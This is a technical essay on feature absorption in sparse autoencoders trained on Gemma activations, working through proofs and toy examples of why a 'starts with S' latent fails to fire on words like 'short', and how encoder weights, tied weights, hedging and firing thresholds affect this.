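Take p points in N dimensions and let C(p, N) be the number of ways to divide them into two classes that a flat boundary through the origin can separate. Now add one more point. For some of the existing divisions, a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point. Tilting it slightly puts the point on either side, so each of these divisions becomes two. Each of the others determines the new point's side and remains one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are C(p, N − 1) divisions of the first sort, and

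C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

For four points in a plane, this gives 8 of the 16 possible divisions. In general, a linear classifier can make every division if there are no more points than dimensions, and exactly half of them if there are twice as many points as dimensions. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, took this second ratio, two random patterns per adjustable weight, as the classifier's natural capacity. In many dimensions, the classifier can make nearly every random division slightly below this capacity and almost none slightly above it.

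With 2,000 dimensions, a latent could therefore learn arbitrary labels for about 4,000 words. A real vocabulary is much larger, and the latent also has to stay silent on all the words that start with other letters. But only the few exceptions have arbitrary labels. The rest follow the first letter, and the success of the probe shows that one direction is enough to classify them.

Exceptions are also much easier to separate one at a time. In *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016) proposed correcting individual mistakes of a finished AI system without retraining it, by adding a small unit that recognises the inputs on which it goes wrong. They proved that a linear boundary can nearly always separate one random point from many others in high dimensions. In 50 dimensions, the probability is about 0.996 even with a billion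 other points.

The proof uses the point's own direction as the classifier. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so the chosen point almost certainly has a length above 0.8. The probability that another random point lies more than 0.8 along the same direction is at most about 4 in a trillion. Even with a billion other points, the chance that any of them lies that far along it is at most about 0.4 per cent. The toy encoder subtracts the exception's own direction, and likewise relies on other inputs rarely lying far along it.

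Bloom's intuition that a large space makes such exceptions easy to learn therefore has some mathematical support, with two reservations. First, Gorban and colleagues add a separate unit for each mistake or group of mistakes, while latent 6510 has to combine its exceptions with the detection of S in a single vector. Second, each exception shifts the pre-activation of every word that overlaps with it, and these shifts add up. Eight exceptions that each overlap with "sand" by 0.1, with random signs, would typically shift its pre-activation by about 0.28.

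The other reservation is that the theorems need points without much structure. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) notes that two sets are no longer obviously separable when the points far outnumber the dimensions, and the results that restore separability are for random samples from suitable distributions. Cover's count requires any N points in N dimensions to be linearly independent. Word activations are far more structured. Variants of a word lie close together, and each word has a slightly different activation in every context, so the encoder vector has to separate clouds of points.

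### Words that resemble an exception

Suppose the component peculiar to "shortly" overlaps with f_short by 0.6. An S-latent with w = f_S − f_short then has a pre-activation of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on "shortly", less than half its usual value. The negative weight on "short" thus also lowers the latent's pre-activation on other S-words, in proportion to their similarity to "short".

The encoder can avoid this by subtracting only what distinguishes "short" from "shortly". To leave "shortly" at 1 and still bring "short" down to 0, it has to subtract a vector of length 1/√(1 − 0.6²), or 1.25, instead of 1. With an overlap of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the length would be 2.3, and this one exception would lower the cosine similarity with f_S to 0.40. The more similar two tokens are, the more the cosine similarity falls when only one of them is excluded. It would be easier to make one exception for the whole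 group of similar tokens, especially if a single absorbing latent fires on all of them, as latent 1085 does on "short" and "SHORT".

A negative weight on the meaning of "short" may also push the S-latent's pre-activation further below zero on similar words that start with other letters, such as "brief". This doesn't matter, because the latent should be silent on those words anyway.

This fits Bloom's remark that first-letter latents sometimes miss a rare token that translates a common one. For example, if a language model represents the meaning of "snake" and its German translation, "Schlange", by largely the same direction, and the S-latent has a negative weight on that direction, then the latent will be nearly silent on "Schlange" as well. At an overlap of 0.9, its pre-activation would be 0.1. This can happen even if the autoencoder has learned nothing about the German word. A fixed list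 of exceptions would not extend to rare words in this way.

Translations can also discourage absorption. The Spanish "culebra" means "snake" too, and if the "snake" latent fires on it and adds "starts with S", the reconstruction is wrong. In the toy case, absorption was weaker when the child feature sometimes occurred without its parent, as "snake" does here without "starts with S". When Miller asked whether such absorption happens only if the translation also starts with S, Bloom replied that it was more likely then, and that he thought of the process as random.

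But Bloom's remark is an anecdote, without an example or a count. The model may also have learned the spelling of rare tokens less well, so their activations would contain less f_S and the latent could miss them without any negative weight. One could test between these explanations by comparing rare S-words that translate an absorbed common word with equally rare S-words that don't, at the same value of a · p. If shared meaning is responsible, the S-latent should miss the translations more often.

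## Why training writes exceptions into the encoder

A negative weight on f_short can silence the S-latent on "short", but training will produce such a weight only if it lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues proved that such a weight lowers the loss in an idealised case with one parent and one child feature.

### The proof

The proof assumes much the same conditions as the toy experiment, but without biases. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the outputs.

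It compares the solutions described earlier, which differ only in δ, the share of the parent's direction that the child's latent absorbs:

w_S = f_S − δ f_short and d_S = f_S

w_short = f_short and d_short = f_short + δ f_S

When both features are present, the two latents output 1 − δ and 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so the loss depends on δ only through the sparsity penalty.

Let p₁₁ be the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the parent is. The outputs add up to 2 − δ in the first case and to 1 in the second, which gives an average of

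p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

The average falls steadily as δ rises. At the toy experiment's rates, where p₁₁ is 0.05 and p₁₀ is 0.20, it drops from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Multiplied by the experiment's penalty coefficient of 0.00003, that drop lowers the loss by only 1.5 millionths. But no other term in the loss offsets it, because δ doesn't affect the reconstruction.

The result is slightly different if the penalty counts the latents that fire, as it does for the Gemma Scope autoencoders. Two latents fire on the joint input for any δ below 1, and only one fires when δ is 1. An exception therefore reduces the penalty only if it is complete, in which case the reduction is λp₁₁.

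Some autoencoders limit the number of active latents directly instead of using a sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained one with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest outputs across a batch so that k latents fire per input on average. They set k to 2 and used twelve perpendicular features. The parent occurred in 40 per cent of inputs, the child in 60 per cent of those, and each of the other ten features in 15 per cent of inputs. The autoencoder again learned a clear absorption pattern, probably because one latent per feature would exceed the limit of 2. An average input contains 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 features. Under full absorption, the parent's latent stays silent whenever the child is present, which lowers the average number of active latents by 0.24 to 1.90.

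### Decoder vectors of length one

The proof may be flawed because some of the saving could come from lengthening a decoder vector. As δ rises from 0 to 1, the decoder vector of the "short" latent grows from length 1 to √2. Any autoencoder can reduce an L1 penalty by making its decoder vectors longer and its latent activations smaller, without representing anything differently. Researchers often fix the length of decoder vectors at 1 to prevent this (Dorrell, 2026, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*).

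With a fixed length, the decoder vector becomes (f_short + δ f_S)/√(1 + δ²), and the latent has to output √(1 + δ²) to write the same thing as before. The outputs on the joint input then add up to

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This still falls as δ increases, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. With the toy rates, the average over all inputs falls from 0.30 to 0.27. About 40 per cent of the saving in the original proof therefore came from the longer decoder vector. The rest came from the fact that the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides combined.

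The saving per unit of δ also shrinks, from 1 at the start of absorption to 0.29 at the end. A weak opposing effect, such as variation in the parent's strength, is therefore more likely to prevent the last part of absorption than the first.

### The encoder as the inverse of the decoder

The encoder vectors in the proof follow from the decoder vectors with a little algebra, though Chanin and colleagues do not make this argument.

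With f_S and f_short as coordinate axes, the matrix whose columns are the two decoder vectors has rows (1, δ) and (0, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −δ) and (0, 1), which are the two encoder vectors, f_S − δ f_short and f_short.

The S-latent must output 1 on f_S alone. On f_S + f_short it must output 1 − δ, because the other latent already writes δ of f_S. The two inputs differ only by f_short, so for any δ below 1 the S-latent's weight on f_short must be −δ. An encoder bias would not change this, since it adds the same amount on both inputs. At δ = 1 the required output is 0, and ReLU outputs 0 for any pre-activation at or below 0, so the weight can be −1 or lower.

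Once the child's latent writes part of the parent's direction, the parent's encoder needs a negative weight for reconstruction to be exact. Without it, the autoencoder would write that part of f_S twice.

The same fact has a consequence that one could check in a trained autoencoder. The parent's encoder vector is perpendicular to the child's decoder vector:

(f_S − δ f_short) · (f_short + δ f_S) = δ − δ = 0

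The decoder vector of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S-probe. If latent 6510 read only the probe direction, its encoder vector would also have a similarity of 0.12 with that decoder vector. If the latent has an exception for "short", this similarity should be close to zero or negative.

The argument is only approximate for a whole autoencoder. Gemma Scope's smaller decoders have about 16,400 vectors in 2,304 dimensions, and a matrix of that shape has no inverse. The argument applies to small groups of latents that fire on related inputs, and only to the extent that the reconstruction is accurate.

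### Whether training finds this solution

Chanin and colleagues' proof compares only solutions within a family they chose in advance. They say that gradient descent will favour a higher δ if the autoencoder learns, or is constrained to use, encoder and decoder vectors of this form. The proof doesn't show whether better solutions exist outside the family, or whether training would ever move from a clean solution to an absorbing one.

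A small extension of the proof helps with the second point. Let the encoder subtract ε of f_short and let the decoder of the other latent add η of f_S, without requiring the two numbers to be equal. The part of the loss that depends on them is

p₁₁(ε − η)² − λp₁₁ε

At the clean solution, ε and η are both zero. A small increase in η would only add error, but a small increase in ε lowers the loss, because the sparsity penalty falls in proportion to ε while the error grows in proportion to ε². Gradient descent therefore moves away from the clean solution, and the encoder changes first. This leaves slightly too little f_S in the reconstruction, so η rises to compensate. As long as λ is above zero, the two keep growing together, with ε slightly ahead.

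An experiment in *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) supports this, although they ran it for another purpose. They used a parent feature that occurred in 25 per cent of inputs and three child features that each occurred in 15 per cent of the parent's inputs, with all four perpendicular to one another. They started the autoencoder at the correct solution, with one latent per feature, and then trained it on 100 million inputs. With the standard loss, the parent's encoder vector gained negative components along all three children.

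It did so even though full absorption would cause some reconstruction error in this case. The children occurred independently of each other, so about 6 per cent of the parent's inputs contained two or more of them. On those inputs, each child's latent would add the parent's direction, so it would be added at least once too often. First letters are unusually favourable to absorption in this respect, because a token can't be both "short" and "snake".

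Autoencoders also normally start from random weights, not from the correct solution, and their loss has many local minima. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that different random starts can produce sets of latents that overlap less than one might expect. Absorption lowers the loss, which explains why training favors exceptions, but this doesn't determine which words become exceptions in a particular run. One could train several autoencoders that differ only in their random start and compare which S-words the S-latent misses. If the lists differ, this would support Bloom's view that the process is partly random.

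### Absorption as a minimum of the loss

Dorrell studies an autoencoder without an encoder, in which each latent's output on each input can be any non-negative number. The decoder vectors have length one, and the loss has an L1 penalty. He asks what must be true of any solution that no small change can improve, so his result doesn't depend on a chosen family of solutions.

For two latents, the condition is that the negative of the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors must lie within the range of each latent's rescaled outputs while the other is silent. Rescaling subtracts the latent's average output and then divides by that average, so an output of zero becomes −1.

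Clean latents for "starts with S" and "short" fail this condition. The "short" latent is silent whenever the S-latent is, so its range is the single point −1. The decoder vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0, which is outside this range. Only two identical decoder vectors would pass. Any strict hierarchy of latents is therefore unstable, whatever the angle between their directions.

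With full absorption, the latents never fire together. At the toy rates, the rescaled output of the "short" latent ranges from −1 to 19 when the S-latent is silent, and the rescaled output of the S-latent ranges from −1 to 4 when the "short" latent is silent. The cosine similarity is now 0.71, and −0.71 lies within both ranges. Dorrell describes absorption as a form of feature splitting in which the general latent comes to represent everything that has no latent of its own.

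The δ proof uses a small change that improves the clean solution. The S-latent fires wherever the "short" latent does, so its output there can decrease slightly without becoming negative, and the "short" latent's decoder vector can make up the difference.

Dorrell also tested the condition on an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, an older and smaller language model. Among the 14 million pairs formed by 3,700 sufficiently active latents, he found no violations on the kind of text used in training, but some on other text. For instance, a latent for French loan words fired so widely on French Wikipedia that it was active every time a certain grammatical latent was.

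This agrees with the theory, but the test is easy to pass. A single input where the child's latent fires strongly and the parent's is silent can make the range wide enough. Finding no violations means that no latent in the sample fired strictly within another, which could be due to absorption, ordinary splitting or a few noisy inputs.

The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so it rules out the clean solution without showing that absorption is the best one. With enough latents, absorption is not the best solution. Dorrell shows that the loss is then lowest when each input needs only one latent, and in the extreme case every input has its own. On this view, a general S-latent survives only because the autoencoder has too few latents to give each S-word its own.

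*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* connects absorption to points where training can get stuck. Its example is a latent that responds to three dog breeds while another responds only to border collies. One theorem shows that if a linear encoder can detect a family of concepts, it can also detect the family while excluding at least one of its members. Another shows that partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement, exist for a wide class of patterns in which one latent responds to several concepts.

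This theory differs from the case of "short" in three ways. It has no sparsity penalty, and the reduction in loss in the δ proof comes entirely from that penalty. It approximates the loss by counting only inputs with a single active feature, whereas "short" always comes with "starts with S". The partial minima it describes have a positive reconstruction error, while the absorbing solution in the δ proof has none. The theory shows that linear exceptions are possible and that training could stop at one, but not that an exception gives a lower loss than a clean solution.

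*HiPACE* gives an exact condition for when "absorption" is cheaper, but it uses the word for something else. There, a parent and its children collapse into a single shared direction. If k children are active at once, and each differs from the shared direction by a component of length α, the collapse pays when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

The formula follows from comparing k separate latents, which add a penalty of λk to the loss, with a single shared one, which adds a penalty of λ and leaves an error of α²k. In simulations, the switch between the two came within 15 per cent of the predicted value in all 30 settings tested. But with only one active child, the right-hand side becomes infinite, because replacing one latent with another doesn't reduce the penalty. The formula therefore can't explain a latent that fails to fire on a single word.

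### Tied weights

All this assumes that a latent's encoder and decoder vectors can differ, and Bloom's second hypothesis was that absorption depends on this freedom.

Suppose the weights are tied, so the S-latent uses the vector (f_S − f_short)/√2 for both encoding and decoding. It still stays silent on "short". But on "sand" its activation is 0.71, and it adds 0.5 f_S − 0.5 f_short to the reconstruction, which leaves out half of the S-direction and includes a negative amount of "short". The squared error is 0.5 on every ordinary S-word.

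The "short" latent could correct this by using (f_S + f_short)/√2. It then also fires on "sand" and writes 0.5 f_S + 0.5 f_short, and the two latents' contributions add up to exactly f_S. With this solution, one fewer latent fires on "short", but one more fires on every other S-word. The table compares the sum of the outputs for three solutions that all reconstruct perfectly with decoder vectors of length one. The averages use the toy rates.

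| Solution | Parent alone | Parent and child | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, tied or untied | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| Absorption, untied | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.27 |
| Exception, tied | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.35 |

The tied exception has the highest loss of the three. It would have a lower loss than the clean solution only if the child occurred in more than about 41 per cent of the parent's inputs, and no single word makes up that large a share of words starting with S.

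This fits the toy experiments, where tying the weights removed absorption and the autoencoder recovered every feature. It also recovered all ten features in nine dimensions, but the reconstruction error was no longer zero. An untied encoder can cancel the overlap between features, but a tied one can't do so without also changing the decoder. For example, if two features overlap by 0.1 and both are present, each tied latent has a pre-activation of 1.1 instead of 1. Without a correcting bias, the reconstruction then contains too much of both features.

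*Broken Latents* reports, however, that tied autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B still seemed to show absorption. If they did, Bloom's second hypothesis can't be the whole explanation, at least outside toy models.

One possible reason is that the toy features all have the same strength. If f_short is x times as strong as f_S, a weight of −1/x is enough to silence the latent, so a tied latent writes only a little of −f_short on other S-words. The squared error there falls from 0.5 at equal strength to 1/(1 + x²), which is about 0.015 for x = 8, the rough upper estimate for "short". Tying would still discourage exceptions, but much less than in the toy experiments. Repeating the toy experiment with a stronger child feature would test this.

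Chanin and colleagues suggest that asymmetry between a latent's encoder and decoder could help to detect absorption, but warn that it may have other causes. Superposition is one such cause. The asymmetry can also be small. By the same calculation, a single complete exception at x = 8 lowers the cosine similarity between the S-latent's encoder and decoder vectors only to 0.99. Comparing the two vectors along the direction of a particular exception would be more informative than comparing them as a whole.

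### Feature hedging

An autoencoder can also mix a parent feature with its child when it is too narrow to give each one a latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this feature hedging, and sparsity does not cause it.

In their simplest example, an autoencoder has one latent for two perpendicular features, a parent and a child. The parent occurs in 25 per cent of inputs, and the child occurs in a fifth of those. The latent should represent the parent and ignore the child, but during training its encoder and decoder both picked up some of the child's direction, about a quarter as much as of the parent's.

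A single latent does best by writing some of the child along with the parent. If it writes only the parent, it misses the child in 5 per cent of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. Always adding a little of the child introduces a small error when the parent is alone but reduces the error when both are present. Leaving out the biases, the best mixture contains 0.24 of the child for each unit of the parent and has an average squared error of 0.038.

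A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this. The child occurs only with the parent, so reading some of the child never makes the latent fire on an additional input. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso calculated the loss for a range of mixtures with penalty coefficients of 0 and 0.1, and the same mixture gave the lowest loss with both. Dorrell's conditions similarly imply that if "labrador" has no latent of its own, an optimal "dog" latent has to include some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

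When a child feature always occurs with its parent, hedging therefore makes the parent latent less likely to stay silent. Hedging gives the latent's encoder a positive weight on the child, so the latent fires more strongly on inputs that contain the child, whereas absorption gives the encoder a negative weight on the child.

But a negative weight can come from hedging instead of absorption. When two features tended not to occur together, the single latent learned a negative component of the feature that had no latent, again in both encoder and decoder. If "short" has some property that is rarer among S-words than among other words, and that property has no latent of its own, hedging could lower the S-latent's pre-activation on "short". The decoder vector of latent 6510 should then also have a negative component along that property, whereas absorption leaves the parent's decoder vector unchanged.

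Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso used this difference to measure hedging in language models. They trained autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, then continued training each on the same additional text with 64 added latents and, for comparison, without them. They measured how far the old decoder vectors had moved along the new latents' directions and subtracted the movement expected by chance. Because they looked only at decoders, the exceptions that absorption adds to a parent's encoder could not affect the result.

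Hedging was much stronger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred with 65,536. In one case, a single latent was added, and it came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. It had apparently contained some of the style-sheet link concept because that concept had no latent of its own.

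Widening an autoencoder therefore replaces one problem with the other. While "short" has no latent, the loss is lowest when the S-latent includes a little of the "short" direction and fires on the word. Once "short" has a latent, the loss is lowest when that latent writes the S-direction and the S-latent stays silent. If this happens in Gemma Scope, most of the S-words on which latent 6510 stays silent should have their own latent, as "short" does, and most of those on which it fires should not.

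## Encoder bias and firing threshold

Latent 6510 might miss "short" because its dot product with the activation falls slightly below the level required to fire. The encoder bias and firing threshold set that level. They can't be the whole explanation, because both are the same for every word. But they affect how strong a negative weight the encoder needs to make an exception for a word, and they can make a latent miss words for which its encoder has no exception.

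### What each constant does

A JumpReLU latent with encoder vector w, bias b and threshold θ has the output

w · a + b if w · a + b > θ, and 0 otherwise

The latent therefore fires exactly when w · a is greater than θ − b, which I'll call the cut-off. Raising the threshold by 0.1 silences the latent on the same inputs as lowering the bias by 0.1. Lowering the bias also shrinks the output when the latent fires, because the output includes the bias but not the threshold. The table shows three latents with the same cut-off.

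| Bias | Threshold | Cut-off | Output at w · a = 0.4 | Output at 0.6 | Output at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| −0.5 | 0 (ReLU) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In the Gemma Scope autoencoders, every threshold started at 0.001 and every encoder bias at zero, so their effect in latent 6510 comes from training. Both are in the public weights, but the bias is hard to interpret alone because Lieberum and colleagues folded the subtraction of the decoder bias into it after training. A strongly negative published bias may therefore only mean that the average activation has a large dot product with w. Judging how strict the latent is requires comparing θ − b with w · a on actual words.

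### Why a constant cannot single out "short"

Suppose that the latent fires on "sand", and that w · a is at least as large on "short" as on "sand". Then

w · a_short + b ≥ w · a_sand + b > θ

and the latent fires on "short" too. This holds for every choice of b and θ. If the latent fires on "sand" and not on "short", w · a must be smaller on "short", and the reason for that lies in the encoder vector and the two activations.

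The encoder vector ranks all inputs by w · a, and the constants only set the cutoff above which the latent fires. Since latent 6510 is silent on "short", w · a must be lower for "short" than for every S-word on which the latent fires and every word on which it fires by mistake.

The argument applies to any nonlinearity that depends only on the latent's own pre-activation and doesn't switch the latent off as that value rises. This includes ReLU and JumpReLU but not TopK.

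To see where "short" falls in the ranking, one could lower the cut-off of latent 6510 until it fires on "short", then count how many words with other first letters it also fires on. If there are few, "short" was only just below the original cut-off. If there are many, "short" ranks among words that lack the S-direction, and something must have cancelled most of the contribution from f_S.

### The bias as a filter against interference

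Latents need a cut-off above zero because feature directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues described this role of the bias in 2022, for small networks that squeeze many features into a few dimensions and then recover them. If only feature i is present, with strength 1, their network's output for an absent feature j is

ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)

When a feature is absent from the input, any output above zero for it is an error. If another feature is present and its direction overlaps negatively with the absent feature's direction, the overlap is harmless because ReLU removes it. A small positive overlap is also harmless if the bias is negative enough. Accordingly, Elhage and colleagues found negative biases together with positive overlaps in networks trained on sparse features.

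"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a network that stored five features in two dimensions by arranging their directions as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine similarity of 0.31, so a bias of −0.31 stops each feature from triggering its neighbours. The bias also reduces the output for an active feature from 1 to 0.69. The network can correct this by using longer vectors with a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, which give 1 for the feature itself and 0 for its neighbours. But this correction is only right for a feature at full strength. At a strength of 0.5, the output is 0.28 instead of 0.5.

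*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) works through a similar problem for a single latent, using a hypothetical feature that is present half the time. When the feature is absent, overlaps with other features still produce dot products with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the dot products have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

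A ReLU latent with a cut-off of 0 gives outputs of the right size but fires on half of the inputs without the feature. Moving the cut-off to 1 reduces these false alarms to about 16 per cent. However, a ReLU latent's output is proportional to the distance from its cut-off, so an input at 2 now gives an output of 1. Doubling all outputs corrects the average but exaggerates the differences, so inputs at 1.5 and 2.5 give outputs of 1 and 3. A JumpReLU latent avoids this problem because it can fire only above 1 while its output still depends on the distance from 0.

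With the cut-off at 1, even this latent misses about 2.3 per cent of the inputs that contain the feature, because their dot product happens to be at least two standard deviations below the average. The latent has not learned to exclude these inputs, and the same word might make it fire in another context.

### Separate gates

The autoencoder that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed separates the decision to fire from the size of the output more explicitly. A Gated latent computes two sums. It fires if

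w_gate · a + b_gate > 0

and its output is then ReLU(w_mag · a + b_mag). This looks like a way around the argument about constants, since the decision to fire now has its own weights. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues made w_mag a positive multiple of w_gate, say r times as long, and found that this sharing slightly improved performance.

With shared weights, the gate is open when w_mag · a exceeds −r b_gate. Adding b_mag to both sides gives the condition

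w_mag · a + b_mag > b_mag − r b_gate

so a Gated latent is a JumpReLU latent whose threshold is b_mag − r b_gate. It can't single out "short" by means of its constants either.

Without shared weights, the gate could read f_S − f_short while the other sum read only f_S. The latent would then be silent on "short" even though the weights that set its output don't include the exception. The exception would still be in the gate's weights rather than in a constant.

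### How to recognise a threshold miss

I use "threshold miss" to mean a case where an input contains the shared direction and has no component that specifically cancels f_S, but its dot product still falls short of the cut-off. The main difference from absorption, where another latent writes the missing direction, is that no other latent writes it in a pure threshold miss, so it ends up in the autoencoder's error.

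The table gives invented amounts of f_S for four cases. The last case uses the absorbed share of 0.78 from the toy experiment with varying strengths and adds a threshold high enough to remove the parent latent's weak output.

| Case | In the activation | Written by the S-latent | Written by other latents | Left in the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary S-word | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure threshold miss | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
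| Full absorption | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial absorption plus threshold | 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

For "short", the ablations rule out the explanation that the feature stayed silent only because its input fell below the firing threshold. Chanin and colleagues added the autoencoder's error back, so if that explanation were right, the model could still have read the first letter from the error, and no single latent would have mattered as much as latent 1085 did.

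It is less clear how many of the other S-words that latent 6510 misses are threshold misses. Chanin and colleagues offer absorption only as a partial explanation for low recall. They found higher precision and lower recall in sparser autoencoders, but a stricter cut-off would have the same effect, so this comparison doesn't settle the question. Their absorption metric can't classify the remaining words either, because it requires one latent to have a much larger effect than all others. A word that fails this test could be a threshold miss, or several latents could together write f_S. Measuring how much of the probe direction remains in the error, (a − â) · p, would help distinguish these cases.

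This test identifies which part of the autoencoder supplies the direction, but it doesn't fully explain why the feature is silent. A threshold miss leaves f_S out of the reconstruction, and training can easily reduce the resulting error by having a latent that already fires on the word add f_S. A word could therefore begin as a threshold miss and later look like absorption.

### How a threshold makes exceptions cheaper

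The S-latent with encoder vector f_S − f_short needed a weight of −1 on f_short because its cut-off was zero. With a bias of −0.3 and a threshold of 0.2, the cut-off is 0.5. If the weight on f_short is −c, the dot product on "short" is 1 − c, so the latent is silent when c is at least 0.5. On "sand" the dot product is 1, so the latent fires with an output of 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 with no bias would also silence the latent on "short" at c = 0.5, but its output on "sand" would be 1.

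Halving the weights quadruples the number of exceptions that fit into an encoder vector at a given cosine similarity with f_S, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the weights. At a similarity of 0.6, with word-specific components eight times as strong as f_S, the limit rises from about 110 exceptions to about 450. This makes it more plausible that a single vector could account for a long list of missed words.

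When other features add noise to the dot product, a smaller negative weight is enough to silence the latent on average, but not reliably. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. With c = 0.5, "short" sits exactly at the cut-off, so the latent fires on it in half of all contexts. This falls to 16 per cent with c = 0.75 and to 2.3 per cent with c = 1. The latent also misses 2.3 per cent of ordinary S-words, which are two standard deviations above the cut-off.

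A positive cut-off also weakens the test that compares the encoder vector of latent 6510 with the decoder vector of latent 1085. If the cut-off is zero, an exception for "short" should lower their cosine similarity from 0.12 to about zero or below. If the cut-off is half of what f_S usually contributes, a drop to about 0.06 could be enough, so a small positive similarity would not rule out an exception.

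### Weak outputs and the L0 penalty

A threshold can set the weak outputs left by partial absorption to zero. In the toy experiment, a threshold of 0.3 would have removed the parent latent's outputs of 0.22 and 0.12 but kept its output of 1.00 when the parent feature was present alone.

Whether silencing a weak output lowers the training loss depends on the sparsity penalty. An L1 penalty shrinks with the output, but Gemma Scope's L0 penalty is λ for any nonzero output, so it falls only when the feature is completely silent. If the reconstruction is otherwise exact and decoder vectors have length one, removing an output of size v adds v² to the squared error, so silence lowers the total loss when v is below √λ. Removing the output of 0.22 adds only about 0.05 to the error, while removing an output of 1 adds 1.

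*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives both kinds of nonlinearity from this sort of trade-off. With an L1 penalty, the best nonlinearity subtracts a constant from every output and sets negative results to zero, as a negative bias does under ReLU. With an L0 penalty, the best nonlinearity leaves large outputs unchanged and sets small ones to zero, as JumpReLU does. The paper's threshold is √(2λ) instead of √λ because its objective halves the squared error.

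Training doesn't compute this formula but arrives at something close to it. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced the method that Gemma Scope uses. Changing a threshold slightly has no effect on most inputs, so the loss on a single input gives no useful gradient. The average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, and its gradient with respect to θ is

(average extra error from silencing a borderline input − λ) × (density of inputs at the threshold)

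The threshold stops moving when silencing the S-latent on a borderline input adds, on average, an error of λ. If an absorbing latent already writes part of f_S on some of these inputs, silencing the S-latent there adds less error, or even improves the reconstruction. With enough such inputs near the threshold, training raises it further, so absorption can make the S-latent harder to activate on all words.

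In practice, only inputs with pre-activations very close to the threshold influence it. Lieberum and colleagues used a window of 0.001, on a scale where the mean squared length of an activation is 1. A word with a pre-activation far above the threshold has no direct effect on it.

The method also complicates the account of how exceptions arise. *Jumping Ahead* notes in a footnote that the L0 penalty gives a gradient only to the thresholds, so all other parameters, including the encoder vectors, learn from the reconstruction error alone. In the idealised proof of absorption, an L1 penalty directly pushed the S-latent's weight on f_short below zero. Nothing pushes it that way in Gemma Scope. If training reached the clean solution, with perfect reconstruction and "short" well above the threshold, the encoder would stop changing.

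Thresholds could still start absorption indirectly. Early in training, when the latents are still poor detectors, a rising threshold may silence the S-latent in some of the contexts where "short" occurs. The reconstruction then lacks f_S in those contexts, and the "short" latent learns to add it. Where the S-latent still fires on "short", the reconstruction then contains too much f_S. Training can reduce this error by giving the S-latent's encoder a negative weight on f_short, which makes the S-latent respond less to "short".

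This sequence is conjecture. A latent gets no gradient for its encoder vector from an input on which it is silent, so the downward push from "short" ends once the latent's pre-activation falls below the threshold. If the conjecture is right, many exceptions should lie only a little below the threshold, unless later changes to the encoder vector move them.

### Latents that require two features at once

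A bias can also turn a latent into an AND gate, which fires only if two features are present together. If the "short" latent has the encoder vector f_S + f_short and a bias of −1, its pre-activation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 on "short" and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 on "sand". If this latent writes f_S + f_short, and an S-latent reads f_S − f_short and writes f_S, the two latents reconstruct both words exactly and never fire together.

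In this construction, the S-latent has a bias of zero and stays silent because of its negative weight. The bias of −1 belongs to the latent that fires on "short", and even that latent does not need the bias if it reads only f_short, as the child's latent did in the toy autoencoder.

The gate is more useful for features that can occur separately, such as "starts with S" and "is capitalised". Write f_cap for the direction of the latter. Three latents can then divide the possible inputs among themselves:

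| Encoder vector | Bias | Writes | Output on S only | Output on capital only | Output on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_S − f_cap | 0 | f_S | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f_cap − f_S | 0 | f_cap | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| f_S + f_cap | −1 | f_S + f_cap | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The autoencoder uses three latents for two features, starting with S and being capitalised, and at most one latent fires on each input. The third latent fires only when both features are present, so the S-latent is silent on every capitalised S-word. The bias is necessary here because without it the third latent would also fire when only one feature is present.

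The gate is exact only when both features have a strength of 1. If both have a strength of 0.6, the output is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 instead of 0.6. A threshold can avoid this error, but it misses weaker pairs. With the weights halved, no bias and a threshold of 0.75, a single feature with a strength of 1 gives a pre-activation of 0.5, so the latent stays silent. When both features have a strength of 0.8, the latent correctly outputs 0.8. When both have a strength of 0.6, the pre-activation is below the threshold and the latent stays silent.

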